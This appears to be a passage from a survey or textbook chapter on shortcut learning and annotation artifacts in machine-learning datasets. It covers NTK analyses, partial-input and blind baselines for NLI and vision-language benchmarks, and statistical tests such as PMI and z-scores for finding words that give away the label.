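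In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built inputs from two hidden features and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger number or by leaving it in a less complicated form. They then compared each network's reliance on that feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a predictive feature is justified.

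When a feature that was right 85% of the time was amplified enough, networks preferred it to one that was right 90% of the time. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but adding a nonlinear hidden layer made it clear, and deeper networks were more biased. In images where the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, a standard image network favoured the colour of the larger shape even when that colour was less predictive. On bird photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat.

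Hermann and colleagues' finding about linear models seems to conflict with the failure that Puli and colleagues produced in one, but most of the difference comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues' inputs had 100 dimensions, but in the main experiments they varied only along the two features, with no separate noise that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

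The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one input affects the output on another. For a network $f$ with parameters $\omega$, it is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\omega f(x)\cdot\nabla_\omega f(x').$$

If two inputs have a large kernel value, a training step on one changes the output on the other a lot. In very wide networks the kernel stays almost constant during training, which makes training easy to analyse. We can split the network's error into patterns across the inputs, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. Under squared error, the part of the error along an eigenfunction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so training removes errors with large eigenvalues first.

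For the two-feature model, the kernel is the dot product of the inputs, and its eigenvalues are 9.66 and 0.34. The first eigenfunction depends almost entirely on the cue. By the time training has removed 99% of the error along the first eigenfunction, it has removed only 15% of the error along the second.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks on data in which most items belong to clusters that share the cue. Features of the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They also keep more influence after training converges. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the weight on a cluster holding a share $\pi$ of the items is $\pi/(\sigma^2+\pi)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the items gets a weight of 0.47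 and one with 5% gets 0.09, but both get a weight of 1 if the variance is zero.

Lim and colleagues use this result to dispute that margins are the main cause. A strong enough penalty on large outputs makes the network converge to the same boundary as squared error, and that boundary still favours the large clusters. Puli and colleagues proved that equal margins removed the shortcut, but in their data the intended feature had exactly the same value for every item in a class, so that feature alone could produce equal margins. When items vary within a cluster, as images do, a linear rule generally can't give them all the same margin. Controlling margins may still help in that case, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will remove the shortcut.

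Their evidence from real photographs is weaker. They found that "shortcut labels" aligned better with the leading eigenfunctions than the true labels did, but they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions.

### When networks abandon shortcuts

In the worked example, the model gradually stops relying on the cue. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes that deeper networks do the same because of weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks the parameters a little at every step. Truong and Truong suggest that a network first reaches a shortcut solution with large parameters, and weight decay then moves it towards one with smaller parameters that uses better features. They predict that the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, and that too little decay would leave the shortcut in place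 while too much would prevent learning.

The experiments give this limited support. In the main one, the colour of a photograph's border matched its class 95% of the time. Accuracy on photographs without borders was 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with intermediate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. The intermediate setting therefore did not do best, though it did in a larger network, ResNet-18. The predicted relation between decay and delay did not hold on these images, and on bird photographs accuracy for the worst group stayed below 10% at every setting. The theory is also inconsistent, since it assumes that shortcut solutions have larger parameters, but one explanation it gives for training reaching them first is that their parameters are smaller.

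A second experiment in the same preprint is more informative. With decay fixed, Truong and Truong changed how often the border matched the class.

| Border matches class in training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

An accuracy of 10.2% is about what random guessing would give with ten classes. Accuracy fell far more in the step from 95% to 100% than in the earlier steps, which suggests that even a small share of counterexamples can lead a model to learn something other than the shortcut.

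### Whether the data or the learner is to blame

Researchers differ on how much to blame the data or the learner. Nagarajan et al. attribute shortcuts to two skews in the training set, and prove that linear models don't rely on the shortcut cue in their simple tasks when both skews are absent. Shah et al., Puli et al. and Hermann et al. blame the learner more, because training settled on the shortcut even though the data also supported a better rule.

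Experiments that vary the data and the learner separately show that both affect how much a network depends on the cue. Duplicating items or changing the border's reliability alters this dependence, as does adding layers or replacing linear units with nonlinear ones. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted cues in images and found that convolutional networks trained at low learning rates still made some use of the real image features. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, almost entirely ignored those features, particularly when they had no information about each patch's position. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simple functions can harm some groups even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, if one group's examples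 are harder for the model.

The condition $B^2(2p-1) > 1$ from the worked example depends on both the data and the model. The cue's reliability, $p$, comes from the data, and someone can measure it by inspecting the dataset. How strongly the cue registers with the model, $B$, depends partly on the architecture, so the same artifact may be harmless to one model and decisive for another.

Such counts can also miss the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on cat and dog photographs, most tinted blue and a few tinted green, with the tint unrelated to the label. When every test photograph was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the failure to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which isn't visible in the images and wouldn't show up in a table of tints by label.

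### What pretraining and model size change

Many classifiers start from a network pretrained on a large general dataset. Pretraining could help by making the intended feature more available. If it multiplied $x_1$ in the worked example by more than about 2.7, the model would classify even the misleading items correctly after the first step. But pretraining could equally amplify the cue, since backgrounds and common words are useful in general data too.

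Pretraining does not remove the problem. Hermann and colleagues found that the background of bird photographs also influenced networks pretrained on ImageNet, and Lim and colleagues obtained their results on birds and faces with a pretrained ResNet-18.

Extra capacity does not reliably prevent shortcut learning either. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a network with 2,000 hidden units ignored the complex features, just as smaller ones did. Four standard image networks trained on pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Hermann and colleagues found that depth made the bias worse. In Truong and Truong's experiment with bordered photographs, a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters scored 69.8% when tested without the borders, while a network with 288,000 parameters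 scored 61.6%, but each was run only once and the two also differed in design. Truong and Truong conjecture that larger language models abandon shortcuts more readily, but they did not test any language models.

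## Testing a dataset by withholding part of the input

A researcher can look for cues in a dataset by training a classifier without part of the input that the task requires. For example, Proebsting and Poliak trained classifiers on hypotheses without the premises. Researchers call such a classifier a partial-input baseline. If it does better than guessing, the part it was given contains information about the label that ideally would not be there. How much a model relies on such a cue depends on the learner as well as the data.

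### The procedure and what to compare it with

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test item, trains a new model on the reduced training items, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test items. A new model is needed because one trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs has never seen a hypothesis alone, and might fail on one even if the hypothesis were enough to predict the label.

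The part of the input given to the model must not contain enough information to do the task. It might be the question without the image, the answer options without the question, or a photograph's background with the object masked out.

The result should be compared with both chance and the majority baseline. Chance is one divided by the number of labels. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, and it can be much higher. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a hypothesis-only classifier on ADD-1, a two-label dataset that tests whether adding or removing an adjective changes what a sentence implies. The classifier scored 85.3%, which is well above the 50% expected by chance but only equal to the majority baseline. It had given the same label every time, and that label was correct for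 85.3% of the test items.

### Hypothesis-only classifiers

Gururangan and colleagues got the two-thirds result on SNLI mentioned earlier with fastText, a very simple off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Without the premises, it scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the majority baseline is 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched part and 52.3% on the mismatched part, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

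Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets with a recurrent neural network, which reads words in order. The table sorts their results by dataset size.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them for a given label | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | workers wrote them for a given label | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20.1 |
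| SPR | templates | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21.1 |
| FN+ | automatic word substitution | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 3.6 |
| JOCI | automatic generation | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5.4 |
| SciTail | exam answers turned into statements | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 6.5 |
| SICK | rules applied to existing sentences | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
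| ADD-1 | an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| DPR | a pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

Poliak and colleagues looked for a link between the gain and how each dataset was built, and found no clear trend beyond the large gains where workers wrote the hypotheses. Size may also matter, because the four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, and the network may have had too few examples to learn cues that were there. Evidence from SICK supports this suspicion. Gururangan and colleagues cite Lai and Hockenmaier's earlier finding that simple features such as negation and word overlap were highly predictive of its labels. Negation can be visible in the hypothesis alone, although measuring overlap requires both sentences.

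The gains also have different causes. On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that saw both sentences. A person who had never seen the premise might guess that the SPR hypothesis "The judge was aware of the dismissing" was true, because judges usually know what they are dismissing. In FN+, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, which made some of the wrong hypotheses ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". A classifier could label these by detecting bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues think that using knowledge about the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language, unlike using statistical quirks of the dataset. A hypothesis-only model's accuracy doesn't show how much it relied on each.

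### The Easy and Hard items

A partial-input baseline can also separate easy test items from hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues labelled an item Easy if fastText classified it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard if it did not. They then trained three leading NLI models on the full sentence pairs. The best, DIIN, got 86.5% of all SNLI items right, with 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On the matched part of MultiNLI, it got 87.6% of the Easy items and 64.1% of the Hard ones right. The other two models had similar gaps, and the researchers concluded that all three relied heavily on artifacts.

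The gap is real, but it is not a direct measure of reliance. Some Easy items contain no cue at all, because fastText guessed them. Suppose that it knew the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guessed the rest with a one-in-three chance of being right. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{3} = 0.67,$$

which gives $k \approx 0.5$. On this crude assumption, about a quarter of the Easy items are lucky guesses.

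The Hard items are biased too. If "no" strongly predicts contradiction, fastText gets most contradictions containing "no" right, and they go into the Easy group. The Hard items containing "no" are then mostly entailment and neutral pairs. A model that gives the word any weight as a sign of contradiction does worse on these items than it would if "no" were unrelated to the label. Mislabelled and ambiguous pairs probably also collect in the Hard group, since no method predicts them well. Both effects lower the Hard score, so 72.7% may underestimate how well DIIN would do on data without artifacts. The score also shows that DIIN used the premises, because a model that read hypotheses exactly as fastText did would get every Hard item wrong.

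Pretrained models later narrowed the gap but did not close it. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved pretraining, on the same Hard items. BERT scored 80.3% on these items and 90.5% on the full SNLI test, while RoBERTa scored 82.7% and 91.7%. The paper also introduced a harsher split based on short phrases that occur with one label at least 80% of the time in training. An item was easy if all its phrases were associated with the correct label and hard if all of them were associated with a wrong one. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy items and 75.8% on the hard ones. InferSent, an older network, scored 97.2% and 58.9%.

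### Asking a language model without the question

The classifiers above learned their cues from the benchmark's own training data. A large language model can take the test with no training on the benchmark beyond a few examples in its prompt, so it has much less opportunity to learn those cues. It can still do surprisingly well with part of the input missing.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. The tests were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), all with four options. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was 33 percentage points,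 by LLaMA-2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answer was right.

Memorisation was one of several explanations that Balepur and colleagues tested. A model that had memorised the test should be able to name the letter of the right answer from the question alone. They tried this with the options missing, with the options blank, and with the correct text repeated under all four letters. Accuracy slightly exceeded the majority baseline only once, so exact memorisation is an unlikely explanation, although these tests would not detect a model that had seen the same questions with the options in a different order.

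Another possibility is that some options look right or wrong in isolation, as an option containing "always" might. The researchers showed the models each option separately and asked whether it was correct. They then converted the answers into a score comparable with choosing from four:

- 1 if the model accepted only the right option, ½ if it accepted the right option and one other, and so on
- ¼ if it rejected all four, which they treated as a random guess
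- 0 if it accepted only wrong options

On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when the models saw all four options together, so the models were comparing the options as well as judging each one separately. On HellaSwag, two of the models scored higher with single options.

Models that compare the answer options can use more than surface cues. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to guess the missing question from the options and then answer its own guess, and this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. They examined 43 ARC items where LLaMA-2 had reached the right answer this way and had written a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of them, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original. Inferring the question takes some skill, though not the skill the test is meant to measure, and it explains only part of the accuracy models reach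 when they see only the options.

A model can exploit the answer options more effectively if it trains on them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, reached strikingly high accuracy on several popular datasets after fine-tuning on the answer choices alone. One of them was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its creators have since released a version with one wrong option per question, but the paper suggests that choosing between two options may be easier than choosing among four. It attributes the problem to the multiple-choice format, which only requires a model to tell the right answer apart from the wrong ones. It favours having the model write an answer and checking that against a reference.

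### Removing the image

For tests about images, the equivalent check, often called a blind test, is to leave out the image. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran this check on current models using PoVisLE, a benchmark whose questions about photographs require knowledge of Polish language and culture. They also tried the reverse, removing the question but keeping the image and answer options. The table gives the results for multiple-choice items.

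| Model | Full input | No image | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning on) | 65.9% | 29.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning on) | 64.1% | 24.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 24.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 4.4% | 53.0% |
| Random guessing | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Chance is so low because the researchers rotated the options through every position and counted an item as right only if the model chose correctly each time. With four options, the probability of doing this by random guessing is $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%. Comparing the blind scores with the usual 25% would have hidden the problem. On the yes/no questions, where chance is 50%, the same models scored between 48% and 54% without the image, so they could infer little from the text of those questions.

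The models kept most of their multiple-choice accuracy without the question. Kołos and colleagues suggest that often only one option fits the image, or that some wrong options are implausible. If a photograph shows a cathedral and the options are four cities, a model can guess what the question was. The team had tried to prevent this while building the benchmark by reviewing items that models answered more than about 60% of the time from the image and options. They also reworked or removed questions that models could answer without the image.

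One weakness of prompting is that the blind score depends on the model as well as the dataset. On the same items, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4.4% and Qwen3.5 scored 29.1%. A model may decline to answer because the image is missing, or its guesses may change each time the options rotate. Someone testing a dataset this way should try several models and give the most weight to the highest score.

### Training on the test set

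A blind test shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not how much it could learn from regularities in the questions, such as the skewed counts in VSI-Bench described earlier. Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure the latter.

1. Remove the images or videos, leaving the questions and answer options.
2. Ask a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, to answer every question without further training, and record its score. This is the zero-shot score.
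3. Divide the questions at random into five equal groups, or folds.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions and correct answers in four folds, and score it on the fifth.
5. Repeat until each fold has been the held-out one, so that every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
6. Subtract the average zero-shot score from the average held-out score.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Numerical answers earn partial credit for being close. If $s(x)$ is the held-out score of question $x$ and $s_0(x)$ its zero-shot score, the result for a benchmark of $n$ questions is

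$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[s(x) - s_0(x)\big].$$

Training on test answers, normally a form of cheating, is acceptable here because the designers do it to audit the benchmark before release, and nobody uses the trained copies for anything else. They use the test set itself because many benchmarks have no separate training set, and other data might not share the quirks of the test questions. The procedure took only 36 minutes on a single GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

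| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Held-out | Difference | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the differences before rounding. The last column is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.)

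The large gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which rely on templates. MMStar is a useful control because its makers had filtered out questions that language models could answer without visual input. Its zero-shot blind score is close to that of VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, and both are near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The two would therefore have looked about equal in a blind test without training, but training raised the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

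MMMU, which asks college-level questions about diagrams, charts and pictures, shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, a higher score than on any other benchmark in the table. Training Qwen2-7B on four fifths of the questions hardly improved its score on the rest, as it should have if patterns in the questions gave away the answers. GPT-4o probably knew enough about the subjects to answer. Blind scores on MMMU also rise when researchers build the same vision-language system around a larger language model, which would tend to know more facts, while blind scores on VSI-Bench stay flat.

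Balancing the answers would help VSI-Bench, but MMMU needs questions that a model can't answer without the images. On both benchmarks, a score on the original questions overstates how well a model uses images.

The −0.7 for MMMU is based on the probability the model gave to the correct option. When Brown and colleagues instead counted how often the model's preferred option was right, training added 5.4 points, about as much as on MMStar. Each copy of the model also had fewer than 700 multiple-choice questions to train on. The subtraction removes the effect of any trick the model had already learned in pretraining, such as favoring longer options because exam writers tend to make the right one longer. If GPT-4o had seen MMMU's questions and answers during training, the results would look the same as if it knew the subjects. The test makes artifacts specific to MMMU an unlikely explanation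 for most of GPT-4o's score, but it can't rule out more general tricks or earlier exposure to the questions and answers.

The large gains are more robust. Questions about the same room can share information, so if questions are assigned to folds at random, the model might learn about a room in one fold and use that information in another. Keeping all questions about a room in the same fold reduced the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs and fold assignments.

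A model can learn these patterns without training on the test questions. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and fine-tuned a video model on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the score with the videos would probably have concluded that the model had become much better at understanding space.

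Trained probes have also revealed cues in benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise unanswerable questions. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal features of a vision-language model that received only the text or only the image of each item. On the MM-UPD benchmark, classifiers given the text-only features correctly predicted whether a question was answerable 90.2% of the time. On TUBench, the image alone gave only 60.9% accuracy on average, but 99.7% on questions about tables. The benchmark's makers had created the unanswerable ones by blanking out table cells, so a classifier only had to detect the gaps. An average over the whole benchmark would have hidden this, so it helps to score each question type separately.

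### When a low score is misleading

He and Chen built a replacement benchmark on which their text-only probe scored 48.2%, about chance. They had made it by training a probe on the same model's text features and discarding the questions whose answers that probe could predict. A similar probe would probably fail on the remaining questions even if a different model could answer them from the text, so the low score is weaker evidence than it looks.

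Even the best possible partial-input model can miss an artifact if the cue is divided between the parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding invented code words to each example, with A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis, so that the pair determined the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
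| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each word occurs once with every label, so a model that sees only one of the two words can be right at most one time in three. With both words, a model can memorise the nine combinations and get everything right without understanding a sentence. Hypothesis-only and premise-only tests would therefore detect no artifacts in a dataset consisting of these nine pairs.

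To test whether real data contain cues divided between the premise and the hypothesis, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had got wrong without the word. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

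Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because one noun looks useless to a person, but that is debatable, since the noun carries some of the premise's meaning. In another of their examples, the extra word is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. A person might also guess that the train was a toy. The code words prove that the test can miss cues divided between premise and hypothesis, but 15% is probably too high an estimate of how often this happens in SNLI. Word overlap is a more familiar case. The amount of overlap can predict the label even when neither sentence does so alone, and only a model that sees both sentences can count the shared words.

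A blind test also cannot find artifacts in the images it withholds. For example, a benchmark could pass every text-only check even if every image with a particular answer had a watermark.

### When a high score is misleading

A high partial-input score shows that a model could do well while ignoring the rest of the input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models trained on complete items actually ignore it. They trained one copy of RoBERTa on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on full pairs, which scored 91%. This suggests that the full model needed the premise for at least a fifth of the items, but for the 70% that the hypothesis-only model got right, it might have used the premise, the artifacts, or both.

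The researchers selected test items that either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a classifier based on words and short phrases could already label correctly. They then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis the same. In one item, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this because it had her walking the ox in a green field. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. Any artifact in the hypothesis still points to the old label. The researchers then tested the full RoBERTa model on 300 such items, 50 for each change of label.

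| Original label | New label | Accuracy on the edited items |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

The average accuracy is 73%. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept giving its old answers and got most of these items wrong. The word-and-phrase classifier got only 16% right, even though it saw both sentences. A second experiment used items in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The researchers rewrote the hypothesis and kept the extra sentence, and RoBERTa got about three quarters of those items right. They concluded that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring part of the input, but that a separate test of the model is needed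 to find out whether it is.

Their paper describes accuracy on the edited items as consistently above 70%, but this is not true of the last row, where the label changed from neutral to entailment and RoBERTa was wrong more often than right. With 50 items, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, but the figure is still well below the others. A likely reason is that workers often made hypotheses neutral by adding details. The model may have learned to treat such details as unsupported, and kept doing so even when the new premise supplied them.

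## Measuring which features give the label away

A hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses give away labels, but not which words are responsible. To find those words, a researcher can count how often each word appears with each label and look for lopsided counts. Deciding which of these matter is harder, because in a large vocabulary some words will have lopsided counts by chance, and others predict the label for good reasons.

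### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues found SNLI's telltale words with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word $w$ and a class $c$,

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

PMI is 0 if the word is unrelated to the class, positive if the word makes the class more likely, and negative if it makes the class less likely. With three balanced classes, $p(c)$ is one third. If half of the hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, its PMI with contradiction is $\log(0.5/0.333)$, or about 0.41 with natural logarithms.

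If half of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, its PMI with that label is 0.41 whether it occurs in 400 hypotheses or in 20, although 10 contradictions out of 20 could easily be luck. The problem is worse for words that occur only once. They appear in a single class, so they get the highest possible PMI, $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and a plain PMI ranking tends to start with misspellings and unusual names.

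Smoothing reduces this problem by first adding a constant to every count. Gururangan and colleagues added 100. With 100 added in each of the three classes, 10 contradictions out of 20 become 110 out of 320, or 34%, while 200 out of 400 become 300 out of 700, or 43%. The rare word drops down the ranking while the common one stays near the top. But the constant is arbitrary, and smoothed PMI has no natural cut-off for deciding which words deserve attention.

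### A test that accounts for frequency

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a standard one-proportion z-test instead. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat p$ of them in class $c$, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word and the class are unrelated, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly how much $\hat p$ differs from $p_0$ by chance. For the word in 400 hypotheses, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667/400} \approx 0.024$, and $z$ is $0.167/0.024 \approx 7.1$. For the word in 20 hypotheses, the standard error is 0.105 and $z$ is about 1.6. Chance would produce at least 10 contradictions out of 20 about 9% of the time, but would almost never produce 200 out of 400.

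| Hypotheses with the word | Of which contradictions | PMI | Smoothed PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| 40,000 | 14,400 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 11.3 |

The last word has the highest $z$, yet only 36% of its hypotheses are contradictions. PMI measures how strongly a word predicts a class, while $z$ measures how strong the evidence is that it predicts the class at all, so both are worth reporting. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" had the highest $z$ for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. None of these words would stand out in a PMI ranking, but they fit the workers' habits described earlier, such as adding a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral.

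SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so a test at the 1% level would flag about 280 of them even if none had any connection to contradiction. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and raises the threshold for $z$ from 2.3 to about 5. A word that appears in contradictions half the time then has to occur about 200 times before the test flags it.

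A less strict option is to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) did this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and then required each feature to pass again on held-out data. It also used Fisher's exact test, which computes probabilities directly from the counts, whereas the z-test relies on an approximation that fails for rare words.

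No correction helps if the occurrences aren't independent. If one worker wrote most of the hypotheses containing a word, $n$ overstates the evidence. A low $z$ doesn't mean a rare word is harmless, since small cues add up. Counting related words, such as all negations, as a group makes these cues easier to detect.

### Competency problems

The z-test needs a value for $p_0$. Gardner and colleagues use equal shares for the classes because they argue that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. With two classes, the condition means that $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$, where a feature is usually the presence of a word.

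Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. They accept that it is more common in positive reviews, and that someone who only wants to sort reviews should use it as a cue. But a competent reader knows it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so in a test of understanding, the correct answer should also depend on the rest of the sentence.

They model how people spoil such a test as biased rejection. Imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever "amazing" appears in a negative example, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Half of the drawn examples with "amazing" are positive, and the writer keeps them all. The other half are negative, and the writer keeps a share $1-r$. The share of positives among the examples that remain is

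$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This is 0.5 when $r$ is 0, two thirds when $r$ is one half, and 1 when the writer rejects every negative example. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles what human bias does to a dataset, not that people work this way. In the model, hiring more writers helps if their biases differ and partly cancel, but not if they all share the same biases, for instance because they read the same instructions.

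Collecting more data from the same writers leaves the bias unchanged and makes it easier to detect. Substituting $1/(2-r)$ into the z-test gives an expected value of

$$z = \frac{r}{2-r}\sqrt{n}.$$

Suppose the writer rejects one negative example in ten, so that 52.6% of the examples with "amazing" are positive. The expected $z$ is 1.7 after 1,000 occurrences, 5.3 after 10,000 and 16.6 after 100,000. Gardner and colleagues mean this when they say that artifacts grow with dataset size. They observed the same effect in SNLI, where a random 24% of the data had far fewer significant words than the whole. Counting significant words is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

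When a weak correlation becomes statistically detectable, a model may also be able to learn it. To check this, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs. For each class, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. In a model trained on SNLI, the high-$z$ words raised the predicted probability of their class more than the low-$z$ words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. The two models had different architectures, so dataset size may not explain the whole gap. As the researchers acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

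### Words that should predict the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that words almost always correlate with labels, even in data that nobody would call biased. He argues from a toy grammar in which every sentence has a subject, a linking phrase and a description, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase, which may contain a negation, and the description.

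If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" will predict positive sentiment. Replacing it with "sushi" would not change the correct label, and the correlation might reverse in another city, so Eisenstein agrees that it is spurious. "Delicious" predicts positive sentiment for a different reason: people usually say what they mean without negating the opposite. If 10% of the sentences in each class use a negation, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. To make every word uninformative, negation would have to appear in exactly half of the sentences in each class, and a larger grammar would need many more such balances.

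The toy grammar also shows that passing the test proves little. In the perfectly balanced version, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment alone, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious, and that someone who knows the task has to judge which correlated features are spurious.

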